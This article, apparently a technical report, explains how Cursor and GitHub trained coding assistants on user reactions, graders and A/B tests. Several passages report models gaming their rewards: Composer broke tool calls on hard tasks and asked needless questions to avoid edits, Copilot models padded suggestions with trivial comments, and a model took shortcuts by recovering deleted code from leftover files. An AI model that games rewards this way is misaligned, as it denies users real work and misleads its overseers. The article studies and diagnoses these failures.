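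Some of the fall in complaints could come from lower latency rather than better code, since users may complain less when they wait less. The model may respond faster because it writes less or takes fewer steps. Jackson and colleagues do not separate the effects of speed and code quality, or say whether speed was part of the reward.

### Broken tool calls

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do something such as read a file or run a command. A call is invalid if, for example, it names a tool that does not exist. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a bad reward by making one. It learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

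In a hypothetical case, 5% of the model's calls on a hard task are broken and the rest are valid. A valid call leads to success 20% of the time, for a reward of 1, and to failure 80% of the time, for a reward of −1, so its average reward is −0.6. A broken call has no reward at all, because the program throws the example away.

The training program never rewards the broken call. It only makes the valid call less likely. But the two probabilities have to add up to 1, so whatever the valid call loses, the broken call gains. If π is the share of broken calls and a single weight controls it, the average change in that weight is

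π(1 − π) × (reward for a broken call − average reward for a valid call)

Discarding an example has the same effect here as giving it a reward of 0, so the second bracket is 0 − (−0.6), or 0.6. With a learning rate of 1, the first average update raises the share of broken calls only from 5% to 5.1%. The process then speeds up, because the weight moves fastest when the two options are equally likely. After a little over 40 updates, half of the calls are broken, and after about 20 more, 90% are.

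On an easy task, where valid calls succeed 90% of the time and earn 0.8 on average, the same formula lowers the share of broken calls. A model that can tell hard tasks from easy ones will therefore learn to break its calls only on the hard ones. The model can learn this without any intention, as long as it makes some broken calls by accident at the start, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke its calls deliberately.

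A baseline can make the problem worse. If the training program subtracts the batch's average reward from every reward, leaving an example out is equivalent to scoring it as average. Suppose the batch average is 0.3. A task on which valid calls succeed 60% of the time earns 0.2 on average, which is positive but below the batch average, so training would favour broken calls there too. Cursor has not said what baseline it used.

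Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the invented case, if a broken call earns −1, the second bracket becomes −1 − (−0.6), or −0.4, and the share of broken calls falls. The penalty must be worse than the average reward for a valid call, even on the hardest tasks. A penalty of −0.5 would still be better than the −0.6 that a valid call earns on average, so the model would keep making broken calls.

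### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so a reply with no edit avoided the penalty for a bad edit. This was harder to recognise as cheating than a broken tool call, because a good assistant asks questions when a request is ambiguous.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. If the user would keep the edit 40% of the time, editing earns −0.2 on average, so the model does better by asking, even when the request is clear but difficult. If the user would keep the edit 70% of the time, editing earns 0.4 on average, so the model should edit.

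Under this rule, the incentive to ask disappears once an edit has a better than even chance of succeeding. In Cursor's actual reward, that incentive never reversed. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a "particular quirk" in the reward function, which they do not describe, and write that the rate of editing would have fallen precipitously if they had not changed it.

One rule that would have this effect, though not necessarily Cursor's, compares each edit with the average edit in the batch and ignores questions. For example, there might be four equally common kinds of request, for which users keep the model's edits 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. The average rewards for these edits are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the overall average is 0.2. The two harder kinds fall below that average, so the model learns to ask questions there instead. The average of the remaining edits is now 0.6,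 which puts the 70% kind below average too. The model then stops editing for those requests, although users would have kept most of the edits. With a finer range of difficulty, some edits would always be below average, and the model would stop editing for more and more kinds of request.

Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function until the rate was stable. It has not published the new formula. The simplest change would be a small fixed penalty for questions. With a penalty of 0.3, the model in the first example would ask only when its edit had less than a 35% chance of surviving. But a fixed penalty also discourages useful questions. Another option is to give the question credit for the edit that eventually follows. If asking raises the chance of a good edit from 40% to 90%, the average reward for the final edit rises from −0.2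 to 0.8, so asking is worthwhile even with a penalty of 0.1. If the chance was already 90%, asking only adds the penalty, and the model should start editing.

Cursor Tab, the inline model, also gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing. This was deliberate and mostly harmless, because a developer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. The same reward suits an agent much less well, because a developer who asked for a bug fix and got an unnecessary question is still waiting for the fix.

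Avoiding difficult edits can also raise the persistence rate, the share of an agent's edits that users keep, which Cursor measured in its A/B tests. Suppose an agent receives 80 easy requests, for which users keep 95% of its edits, and 20 hard ones, for which they keep half. Users keep 86 of its 100 edits. If it instead asks a question on 10 of the hard requests and the work stops there, users keep 81 of its 90 edits, or 90%. That is a relative increase of 4.7%, about twice the improvement that Cursor reported, but users have five fewer useful edits. Jackson and colleagues do not report whether the two groups in the A/B test received edits equally often, so the persistence rate alone does not rule out that the agent avoided difficult edits.

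### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere in the process that collects and scores users' reactions. But they argue that it is also harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done are less forgiving. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

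That last statement is true, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want. Reward hacking happens where it doesn't, as it did in both of Composer's hacks. The broken tool calls may have annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance never affected the training. In the second case, the reward didn't penalize unnecessary questions, however tired of them users became. An engineer had to notice that the editing rate was falling and rewrite the reward.

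The claim is more convincing as a point about evidence. Live use produces plenty of information that is not part of the reward, such as complaints and changes in how often the agent edits. Engineers can compare this information with the reward and investigate when the two diverge, which is presumably what Jackson and colleagues mean when they describe each attempted hack as a bug report. The check works only for behaviour that somebody measures or that users notice. If an agent hides an error well enough for the user to keep the code, the reward will be high and the user won't complain.

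Cursor's later work also shows that engineers can catch cheating in simulated training. For Composer 2.5, the company created large numbers of practice tasks. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and the model has to rebuild it so that the project's tests pass. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two shortcuts. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function's definition from a file that a Python type checker had left behind. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct a library's interface. Cursor found both shortcuts with monitoring agents, without involving users.

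A reward hack on practice tasks also does no harm while engineers look for it. In live training, people trying to finish their work get the broken tool calls and pointless questions. Cursor runs tests before each release, but tests of whether the model can solve a task may not show how often it avoids one.

Training on real sessions avoids one weakness of simulation. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains that practice environments must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake. The model could then learn habits that apply only in simulation.

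### Tasks that take hours

In March 2026 most of Composer's interactions were short, and the model got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result rather than a single edit.

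Waiting for clearer feedback helps only if the gain in clarity makes up for having less of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a user's reaction to a single edit matches its real quality 60% of the time, and a reaction to a finished task does so 90% of the time. Random errors then shrink the measured difference between good and bad work to 20% of its true size in the first case and 80% in the second. The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so one reaction to a finished task is about as informative as 16 reactions to single edits. A company would therefore learn about as much overall if feedback became 16 times rarer.

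That calculation concerns only how well feedback measures the quality of what the user sees. A judgment of a whole task also has to cover many more steps, which makes credit assignment harder. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* reports that this later model averages 110 steps per task on CursorBench at one of its higher effort settings.

Long tasks also fit badly into a five-hour cycle. If, for example, Cursor collects data for four hours of each cycle and users start tasks at a steady rate, three-quarters of the tasks whose feedback takes one hour will produce a reaction in time, but only a quarter of those whose feedback takes three hours. Short tasks would be overrepresented in the training data because they finish first, and the model could get worse at long tasks with little evidence of it in the batch. Cursor could wait longer between updates, which would slow learning, or train on reactions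 to older checkpoints, which would lose some of the benefit of on-policy data. Jackson and colleagues wrote only that they were working to adapt the loop.

Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Live training suits this because the data comes from the same people who will use the model. But a narrower group produces fewer reactions. A company whose developers run 10,000 agent sessions a day would need about six days to detect a rise in approval from 25% to 26% between two versions, even if every session were independent.

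### Feedback aimed at one step

Composer 2.5 uses a more direct method for assigning credit within a long session. In Cursor's example, an agent tries to call a tool that does not exist, gets the message "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake has almost no effect on the final reward, so training on that reward alone does little to prevent it.

With targeted textual feedback, the training program inserts a short hint into the model's input at the point where the model made a mistake. In Cursor's example, the hint is a reminder that lists the available tools. The program then compares the model's probabilities for possible next outputs with the hint (the teacher) and without it (the student). Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only.

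Suppose that without the hint the model gives a 60% probability to a missing tool called `find_text`, 30% to an existing tool called `grep`, and 10% to other calls. With the hint, the probabilities become 2%, 85% and 13%. Cursor measures the gap with a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one standard version, each of the student's probabilities s is compared with the teacher's probability t for the same output:

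D = sum of s × log(s / t)

Here D is about 1.70. If training moves the student to 30%, 60% and 10%, D falls to about 0.58, and it reaches 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. The training program reduces this gap while continuing to raise the ordinary reward for the whole session. The model doesn't get the hint when it is in use, so it has to learn to choose `grep` without it.

This gives the model more information than a penalty would, because the teacher's probabilities identify `grep` as the replacement. A penalty on `find_text` would only make that call less likely, and some of the lost probability might go to another bad call. The correction also leaves the hundreds of valid calls unchanged.

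The method depends on finding the right moment and writing a useful hint. Both are easy when the computer returns an error message, but much harder when the agent chose a poor design at step 20 and the consequences appeared at step 90. Cursor applied the method to behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, but has not explained how it selected the moments or who or what wrote the hints. The teacher is the same model with the hint added, so the method can teach the student only what the model can already do when prompted. Cursor reports no comparison between training with and without textual feedback, so we don't know how much the feedback contributed to Composer 2.5's performance.

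Textual feedback addresses credit assignment in simulated training as well as live training, because it does not require live users. An error message can reveal the mistake, and an engineer or another model can write the hint.

### Live training after Composer 2.5

Cursor's public accounts do not make clear whether live training continued after the March 2026 report. The Composer 2.5 announcement covers textual feedback, practice tasks and training infrastructure, but does not mention updating the model from users' reactions. Cursor trained the later models, which carry the name Grok, with SpaceXAI, the AI division of its new owner.

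According to Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5*, the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording real interactions between developers and agents, followed by reinforcement learning on difficult, realistic problems. This is learning from stored records. The announcement does not describe a cycle in which Cursor deploys a checkpoint, scores users' reactions to it and trains again.

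The next two announcements do not describe such a cycle either. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists further training on selected engineering data and model-generated data, then training on examples produced by Grok 4.5, and finally reinforcement learning on a range of agent tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that this model, released in September, had a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. On 10 November Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Cursor's product was renamed Grok Build at the end of that month, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

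Live training may have become less attractive for practical reasons. If a problem takes many hours to solve, the user cannot judge the result within a five-hour cycle. SpaceXAI also sells Grok 4.7 to other companies, which connect it to their own software and may object if the model changes several times a day. Each new checkpoint would also differ slightly from the version that passed the safety tests before release.

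None of these reasons would prevent Cursor from continuing to train on live use behind Auto, where users do not choose a particular model and Cursor could change the checkpoint without announcing it. The Grok announcements are about agents, so they do not show how Cursor now trains its inline model.

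## Randomised experiments at GitHub Copilot

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, use users' reactions less directly than Cursor, which trained its models on them. A grader scores Copilot's inline suggestions during training, and engineers then test the most promising models in randomised experiments on users. Unlike Cursor, Microsoft has published confidence intervals for its latest experiments, which show how much a company learns from a week or two of accepted and dismissed suggestions.

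### From acceptance rate to retained code

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues saw the same tendency when they used predicted acceptance to decide where a suggestion should end. GitHub then added other measures to optimise for, including the number of accepted characters that stay in the file. The completion model GitHub described in 2025 raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also responded faster, which may explain part of both gains.

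During reinforcement learning, early versions of this model earned reward by making their completions longer with too many comments, so GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary ones.

GitHub trained a separate model to suggest a developer's next edit. It first trained the model on pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review. Pull requests show finished code but not the order of the edits, and they include almost no cases where the model should suggest nothing. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code. GitHub therefore recorded editing sessions from employees who volunteered, trained on those, and later added reinforcement learning with a grader built on a large reasoning model.

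Two of the 2025 releases had A/B results much like those of Cursor Tab. In May, the new model showed suggestions 18.8% less often, and developers accepted them at a 23.2% higher rate. In November, the figures were 24.5% and 26.5%. If these are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions per opportunity stayed about the same in May (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00) and fell by about 4.5% in November (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955). GitHub does not describe rapidly updating the model on users' live reactions, so a company can apparently train a model to make fewer suggestions without doing that.

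*Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a model that predicts where in a file the next edit belongs, which may be hundreds of lines away. In an A/B test, the first version increased the amount of code written through next edit suggestions by 23%, but users rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The engineers then added reinforcement learning with a reward that compared the predicted location with where the developer's cursor actually went, so it needed neither accepts nor a grader's opinion. The reward was higher for closer predictions and lower for unnecessary jumps. The updated model increased the amount of code written and lowered the rejection rate, although Duvvur and colleagues give no figures for this version.

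Developers move the cursor whether or not the assistant shows anything, so this reward avoids the gap in the data that hidden suggestions leave. But it treats the developer's own next move as the right answer. If a developer forgets to update a distant function call, a suggestion to go there would be especially useful, but the reward would count it as a mistake.

### One model and a pass-or-fail grader

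Copilot then had separate models for completions, nearby edits and distant edits, and the editor always tried the completion model first. The first part of VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) gives the example of a developer who has typed `class Fa` in a program about feeding penguins. The completion model can only add to those letters, so it suggests `FastingPenguin`. A better suggestion would replace `Fa` with `Fish`.

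Microsoft merged the three models into one that can choose any of these edits. It first combined nearby and distant edits in a "2-in-1" model, then added completions to make a "3-in-1" model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, published in November 2026, describes the training and the experiments. Paid Copilot users can now use the model in VS Code, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026).

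Each practice task has a reference answer, which is either an edit or no edit. The grader gives every attempt a reward of 0 or 1:

- Fixed rules give 0 to an attempt that breaks the output format, repeats neighbouring code, or stops a file from compiling that compiled before.
- If the reference answer is no edit, the attempt earns 1 for leaving the code alone and 0 for changing it.
- If the reference answer is an edit and the model suggests nothing, a language model scores that decision from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more is a pass.
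- If both the reference and the attempt contain edits, the language model scores the attempt in steps of 0.1, and 0.8 or more is a pass. The attempt does not have to match the reference, which serves only as an example of a good answer.

The language model applies 14 criteria, including whether an edit is correct, whether it is necessary and whether it fits the developer's recent changes.

Under this rule, suggesting nothing can earn the full reward or none of it. Cursor Tab's reward for showing nothing is always 0, and Composer exploited a reward that did not score inaction by asking needless questions. Microsoft's grader does score inaction, but leniently. The engineers found that models performed better with users when the grading standard allowed silence in ambiguous cases.

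The model attempts each task eight times, and the training program computes a baseline from the eight rewards. If the baseline is the average reward and six attempts pass, it is 0.75, so each pass counts as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75. If all eight pass, every reward equals the baseline and the model learns nothing from that task. Training therefore skips tasks that are too easy or too hard for the current model. The upper limit is a pass rate of 90% to 95%, and the lower limit is 20% to 50%, depending on the type of task.

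### Tuning the grader on accepts and dismissals

Users' reactions enter this process through the grader's written instructions. Microsoft collected cases where developers had accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion. The grader judged the same cases, and the engineers sorted the results into agreements, false negatives (the grader failed a suggestion that the developer had accepted) and false positives (it passed one that the developer had rejected). A coding agent then looked for patterns in a sample of each group and revised the instructions. After 24 rounds, the error rates had almost stopped changing, and false negatives had fallen by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1%.

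The grader became better at recognising what developers accept, but hardly better at recognising what they dismiss. This may be because many dismissals have little to do with the code, as the earlier evidence on timing suggests. But Microsoft does not give the starting error rates, so there may simply have been fewer false positives to remove. It also measured the improvement on the examples it had used for tuning, so the grader would probably do less well on new ones.

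This indirect method makes good use of scarce reactions. A policy gradient update needs reactions to the current version of the model, but an old reaction can still show whether developers wanted a particular edit in a particular situation. The engineers could reuse the same examples in all 24 rounds, and the finished grader could judge any number of new suggestions.

The engineers also tried selecting training examples using only fixed rules based on recorded outcomes, but the resulting data did not improve the model. The rules let in weak edits and excluded useful ones. The engineers concluded that a recorded outcome is a useful signal but does not show that an edit is coherent or good enough to imitate. Microsoft therefore had a language model check each example before adding it to the training data.

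### A bonus for multiple edits

A grader doesn't prevent reward hacking if its designers add a flawed rule to the score. The unified model can return several edits in one response, and the editor can show the second as soon as the developer accepts the first. Early versions mostly returned one edit, so Microsoft tried adding a score bonus for responses with more edits.

In one version, the reward started with the language model's score. The program added 0.1 for two edits or 0.2 for three or more, and subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. It then raised the result to the fourth power, which widens the gap between good and mediocre scores. Suppose one useful edit scores 0.8. The penalty lowers this to 0.7, and 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. If the assistant adds a pointless comment as a second edit, the language model might score the pair at only 0.7. The bonus raises this to 0.8, so the final reward is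 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which is 70% higher than the reward for the useful edit alone.

The models did learn to add trivial comments. Microsoft compared nine candidates trained with some form of the bonus and nine trained without it. A language model judged whether a developer would accept each suggestion, given how a developer had reacted to an earlier suggestion in the same situation. The median acceptance rate by this measure was 30.7% with the bonus and 34.4% without it, while the median number of edits per response was only slightly higher with the bonus, at 1.41 compared with 1.33. Formatting errors were also more common with the bonus. However, the median judged rejection rate was better with the bonus, at 21.6% compared with 23.0%. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the bonus caused the difference in quality.

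GitHub's completion model had also padded its output with comments. Comments are a safe way to add length because they don't change what the code does. A response needed a quality score of at least 0.7 from the language model to qualify for the bonus, but this didn't prevent the padding. Microsoft dropped the bonus and put such trade-offs into the language model's instructions, where they are harder to exploit than a simple count.

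### Extra graders for single faults

Grading instructions also have limits. When a developer adds a `password` field after `email`, the model should repeat the change wherever it is needed. The 2-in-1 model often wrote the right text in the wrong place, such as before `email` or a line too late. The main grader did not reliably detect these errors, and the engineers suspected that adding another criterion to its 14 would make it less accurate on the others.

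The engineers wrote an auxiliary grader that checks only for this fault and runs only when an edit inserts code. If the attempt fails it, the reward is 0 whatever the main grader decides. They also included each of their 355 corrected examples of the fault five times in the training data. During the next stage of training, the share of insertions that passed the check rose from 73.2% to 76.9%. Microsoft introduced both changes together, so this result does not show how much each contributed.

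Some edits are correct but inefficiently written, such as one that deletes a line and adds it back unchanged. Models trained with a grader that failed these edits tended to do worse on completion problems with unit tests. Microsoft's final grader ignores such inefficiencies and fails only edits that the editor cannot apply or that leave a visible defect.

### What changed for users

For each experiment, Microsoft selects a small random fraction of eligible VS Code users and splits them equally between the new system and the current one. Most experiments last at least seven days. The engineers average nearly every outcome per user, so that one developer's many reactions don't count as independent evidence. They report each result with a 95% margin of error. For example, a change of −2.63 ± 9.35% means the data are compatible with anything from a 12% fall to a 7% rise.

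That was the result for accepted suggestions when the 2-in-1 model replaced the separate models for nearby and distant edits. The clearest gains were in efficiency. Suggestions appeared 6.77 ± 1.98% sooner, and the model produced 58.93 ± 1.54% fewer tokens per response. Dismissals changed by +16.00 ± 19.10%, which is not statistically significant. However, that range includes an increase of up to 35%, so the experiment could not rule out that the new model was more annoying than the old ones.

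Microsoft next tested whether the 2-in-1 model could also replace the completion model without further training. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 22.45 ± 11.24%, and characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 18.99 ± 11.73%. The engineers suspected that many completions were too short, and that developers accepted a promising start but later rewrote or deleted it because the rest was missing. They added examples of longer completions and another auxiliary grader, which fails incomplete suggestions, such as a function's first line without its body. This grader counters the incentive to offer fragments that counting accepts creates. The average edit grew from 38 to 59 inserted characters, but five later candidates still had significantly fewer retained characters than the system in use.

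Two experiments compared the final 3-in-1 model with the 2-in-1 model plus the old completion model. One changed only the model, while the other also changed how the editor, or client, requested and displayed suggestions.

| Outcome per user | New model only | New model and client changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +7.73 ± 6.85% | +4.78 ± 6.22% |
| Suggestions accepted | +2.92 ± 7.50% | +4.43 ± 7.41% |
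| Suggestions dismissed | +12.24 ± 12.20% | −10.06 ± 9.85% |
| Characters retained after 30 seconds | −13.27 ± 7.45% | −3.25 ± 5.67% |
| Time to display | −10.82 ± 1.59% | −11.00 ± 1.12% |

Microsoft measured 12 outcomes in each experiment. If nothing had changed and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing 5% by 12, so a result needs a p-value below about 0.0042. The 10.06% fall in dismissals (p = 0.0453) and the 12.24% rise in dismissals with the new model alone (p = 0.0492) do not meet this threshold. The faster display meets it easily in both experiments, as does the fall in retained characters with the new model alone (p = 0.0005). The evidence that the new model reduced the amount of code users kept is therefore stronger than the evidence that the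 final system reduced dismissals.

In September, before the full results appeared, the second part of VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reported "measurable improvements in user satisfaction". The later report only weakly supports this claim. Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the most active users in an internal test of the 3-in-1 model, and 25 replied. Three thought suggestions had improved, and the other 22 noticed no difference. The respondents knew they were in an experiment and had to compare the new suggestions with their memory of earlier weeks.

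### How the editor changes the feedback

If a developer ignored a completion and moved the cursor, the editor might show the same text again as a next edit suggestion. The developer would then press Escape, which the log recorded as a dismissal. One client change stopped these repeats and cut dismissals by 22.40% with the model held fixed. The margin of error was 8.87%, so the result remains clearly significant after the correction. Accepted suggestions and retained characters did not change significantly.

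The group with this change was also the treatment group in the final test of the new model with all client changes, so the two results can be combined. This group had about 10% fewer dismissals than the old system (a ratio of 0.8994) and about 22% fewer than the new system without the change (0.776). Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that without this single display setting, the new system would have had about 16% more dismissals than the old one, though the estimates are uncertain.

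As with badly timed suggestions, a reward based on raw dismissals would have penalised the model for the editor's behaviour. Training would have made the original completion less likely, even though the developer had merely ignored it the first time.

The number of suggestions users accept also depends on the editor. Copilot can display the first part of a completion while the model is still generating the rest. When Microsoft switched this off, users accepted 10.22 ± 5.44% fewer suggestions. In another comparison, the engineers returned to a slower way of generating the same model's output. Suggestions took 11.44 ± 1.16% longer to appear, and users accepted 7.87 ± 5.50% fewer.

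The form of a suggestion may also affect how often developers dismiss it. With the final system, developers dismissed 1.74% of suggestions that appeared as grey text and 5.29% of those in other forms, such as a side-by-side rewrite. These forms contain different kinds of edit, so the display may not be the only cause. But a reward based on dismissals would still favour grey text, and the model might learn to offer completions when a rewrite would be more useful.

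Some survey respondents complained that suggestions intercepted the Tab or Enter key. If a developer presses Tab to indent a line just as a suggestion appears, the log may record an acceptance the developer didn't intend.

### Faults that the experiments missed

In an early round of experiments, two versions of the 2-in-1 model met all of Microsoft's numerical criteria. When the engineers tested them further, they found that both were unfit for release. The models made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code.

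An experiment can miss such faults because it averages over everything users do. If one suggestion in a hundred is badly misplaced, the effect on total accepts is tiny compared with a margin of error of 7% or more. A misplaced line also counts as accepted even if the developer accepts it and then moves it by hand.

This discovery led Microsoft to create its screening test of 19 cases. Even within the two training runs that produced the released models, scores ranged from 14 to 19 and changed noticeably between nearby checkpoints, so the engineers tested extra checkpoints around the best ones. A company that updates its model every few hours has less time for such a search. The released 3-in-1 model still fails one case, in which it duplicates code. Every 3-in-1 checkpoint Microsoft evaluated had this fault. The engineers judged its impact to be limited and accepted it in exchange for better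 completions.

### The cost of choosing a model

The 2-in-1 model took 173 reinforcement learning runs and the 3-in-1 model another 35, for a total of 208. Microsoft tested 24 candidates on users to find two it was willing to release. It also made 113 changes to the editor. GitHub had a similar experience earlier, in the summer of 2025, when it tested nearly thirty next edit models and found none good enough to replace the one from May.

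The experiments could detect only fairly large effects. The margin of error for accepted suggestions in the final test was 7.41%, which implies a standard error of about 3.8%. By the same reasoning as in the sample-size formula, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of about 2.8 standard errors, or 10.6%. To detect a 2% improvement with the same reliability, Microsoft would need about 28 times as many users. Smaller effects are hard to detect because each experiment exposes only a small fraction of users to an unproven model, and because users differ greatly in how many suggestions they see and accept. Traffic is not the limit, since Copilot's inline suggestions generated over 61 billion successful model requests in 90 days.

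The benefits Microsoft reports for its released models are probably somewhat too large, because it measured them in the same experiments it used to select those models. A candidate that happens to draw a favourable group of users is more likely to win. Repeating the experiment with new users would give a fairer estimate, but it would take at least another week.

Offline tests need no users and would be a much cheaper alternative if they could predict these results. Microsoft compared its five offline benchmarks with the online outcomes of 20 candidates and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found no statistically significant correlations. The most promising benchmark used a language model to judge suggestions in situations where users' earlier reactions were known. Candidates with a higher ratio of acceptances to rejections by this model tended to get fewer dismissals from real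 users, with rank correlations of −0.71 for the 2-in-1 candidates and −0.45 for the 3-in-1 candidates. But the ratio had almost no correlation with retained characters for the 2-in-1 candidates, and a negative one for the 3-in-1 candidates.

Scores on another benchmark, which replays recorded editing sessions, correlated positively with dismissals (0.84 and 0.60). This may be because models that make more suggestions cover more of the edits the benchmark tests for, but also interrupt real users more often.

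Offline tests may still be useful despite these results. Each correlation is based on ten or fewer experiments, so even a correlation tested alone would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The engineers had also used some of these benchmarks to choose which candidates to test on users, so most poor models never reached an experiment. A benchmark that reliably removes bad models can still fail to rank the good ones.

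### Users who want different things

Even a precise average would hide disagreement between users. Some developers told GitHub that next edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted more of them. Suppose half of users want to see a suggestion if it has at least a 15% chance of being right, and the other half only if it has at least a 45% chance. A suggestion with a 30% chance is then worth +0.15 to the first group and −0.15 to the second, by the threshold formula for Cursor Tab. Its average value is zero, and collecting more reactions from both groups would not change that.

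Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, describe a way to let users choose how eager inline suggestions are. They trained the inline model to respond to a short tag for low or high eagerness, which the editor adds to the model's input. For each training situation, they collected good suggestions from several versions of the model and sorted them by the number of characters changed. They used the smaller changes as examples of low eagerness and the larger ones as examples of high eagerness.

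The number of characters is a rough measure of how intrusive a suggestion is, since a badly timed short edit can interrupt a developer more than a well-timed long one. But developers set the level of eagerness directly, so Copilot does not have to infer it from accepts and dismissals. GitHub has also explored adjusting eagerness automatically to each developer's reactions, which would require the assistant to distinguish between a developer who dislikes interruptions and one who is reacting to a series of bad suggestions.

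## What usage records contain and why most go unused

Cursor and Microsoft publish summary figures about their users' sessions, but not the sessions themselves. Public collections of logs are much smaller and come from people who agreed to share their work, but they show individual reactions in context. Seeing those reactions in context helps explain why a company with millions of them might still train mainly on something else.

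### Coding sessions recorded in public

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed a recording tool made by the company Entire. The tool saves a transcript of each session with a coding agent and links it to the commit that followed. The researchers searched GitHub for public repositories containing these transcripts. They then replayed all the agent's edits in order and compared the result with the commit to see which of the agent's lines the developer had kept.

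The dataset first came out in April 2026, and by September it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% came from Entire's own repository. An average session contained about 13 user messages, and the agent made about nine tool calls per message. The low number of calls per message is encouraging for credit assignment, because a complaint about the agent's last reply usually concerns a few steps rather than the whole session.

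Developers used the agents in very different ways. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. In another 25% it wrote none, and developers used it to explain code, find bugs or handle version control. A reward based on retention would have nothing to measure in those sessions, even if the agent saved the developer a lot of time.

Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. Users deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest. Deleted code sometimes returns in another form, so the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases, nothing like the deleted code appeared in the commit.

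In the April release the survival figure was only 44.3%. Agents may have improved in the meantime, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. A company that compared the retention of two checkpoints in different months would have the same difficulty separating improvements in the model from changes in the sample.

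The sample also leaves out some of the worst sessions. If a developer gives up and discards everything, there is no commit and the transcript never reaches the public repository. If developers had abandoned another 20 lines for every 100 that agents wrote in the recorded sessions, the true survival rate would be about 50%. Everyone in the sample had chosen to install a new tool and publish their sessions, and none of them were working on a company's private code. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents might do worse on undocumented old code in companies, or better where internal libraries are well organised, but logs from volunteers cannot show which.

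### Why surviving code need not be good code

Users may keep an agent's code because it is good or because they didn't look at it closely. They kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% where the developer and the agent both contributed, so a measure based on retention alone would rate the first kind of session higher.

Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit. Commits introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote nearly all the code, 0.15 where the agent and developer shared the work, and 0.12 where the developer wrote all of it. The sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything had the highest retention, but they also had about three times as many new security findings per line as the shared sessions.

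This doesn't prove that the agents caused the difference. People who leave all the coding to an agent may be less experienced or work on different kinds of projects. Some of the findings are also minor. A third concern one setting in automated build files, which refers to outside code by a label that the code's owner can later point at different code. But a retention reward would treat a line with a security flaw the same as a sound one if the user kept both.

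### How often users object, and what they mean

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The figure is 50.2% with interruptions included. Most of the sessions still went well. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50. People who rated a sample of 100 sessions gave 88 of them at least 50.

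Objections are therefore a normal part of successful work, and many of them are not complaints about quality. Corrections include messages from users who have changed their minds, such as "actually, let's do X instead". The rate of objections also depends on the task, and was 74% for work on user interfaces, where people often have to see a design before they know what they want. A reward that penalised every objection would give the model low scores for interface work, unless training compared each session only with others of the same kind.

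Some reactions are easier to tie to a specific cause. Agents can present a plan for approval before they start editing. Presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. A user who interrupts at that point is almost certainly objecting to the plan, and no code has changed yet.

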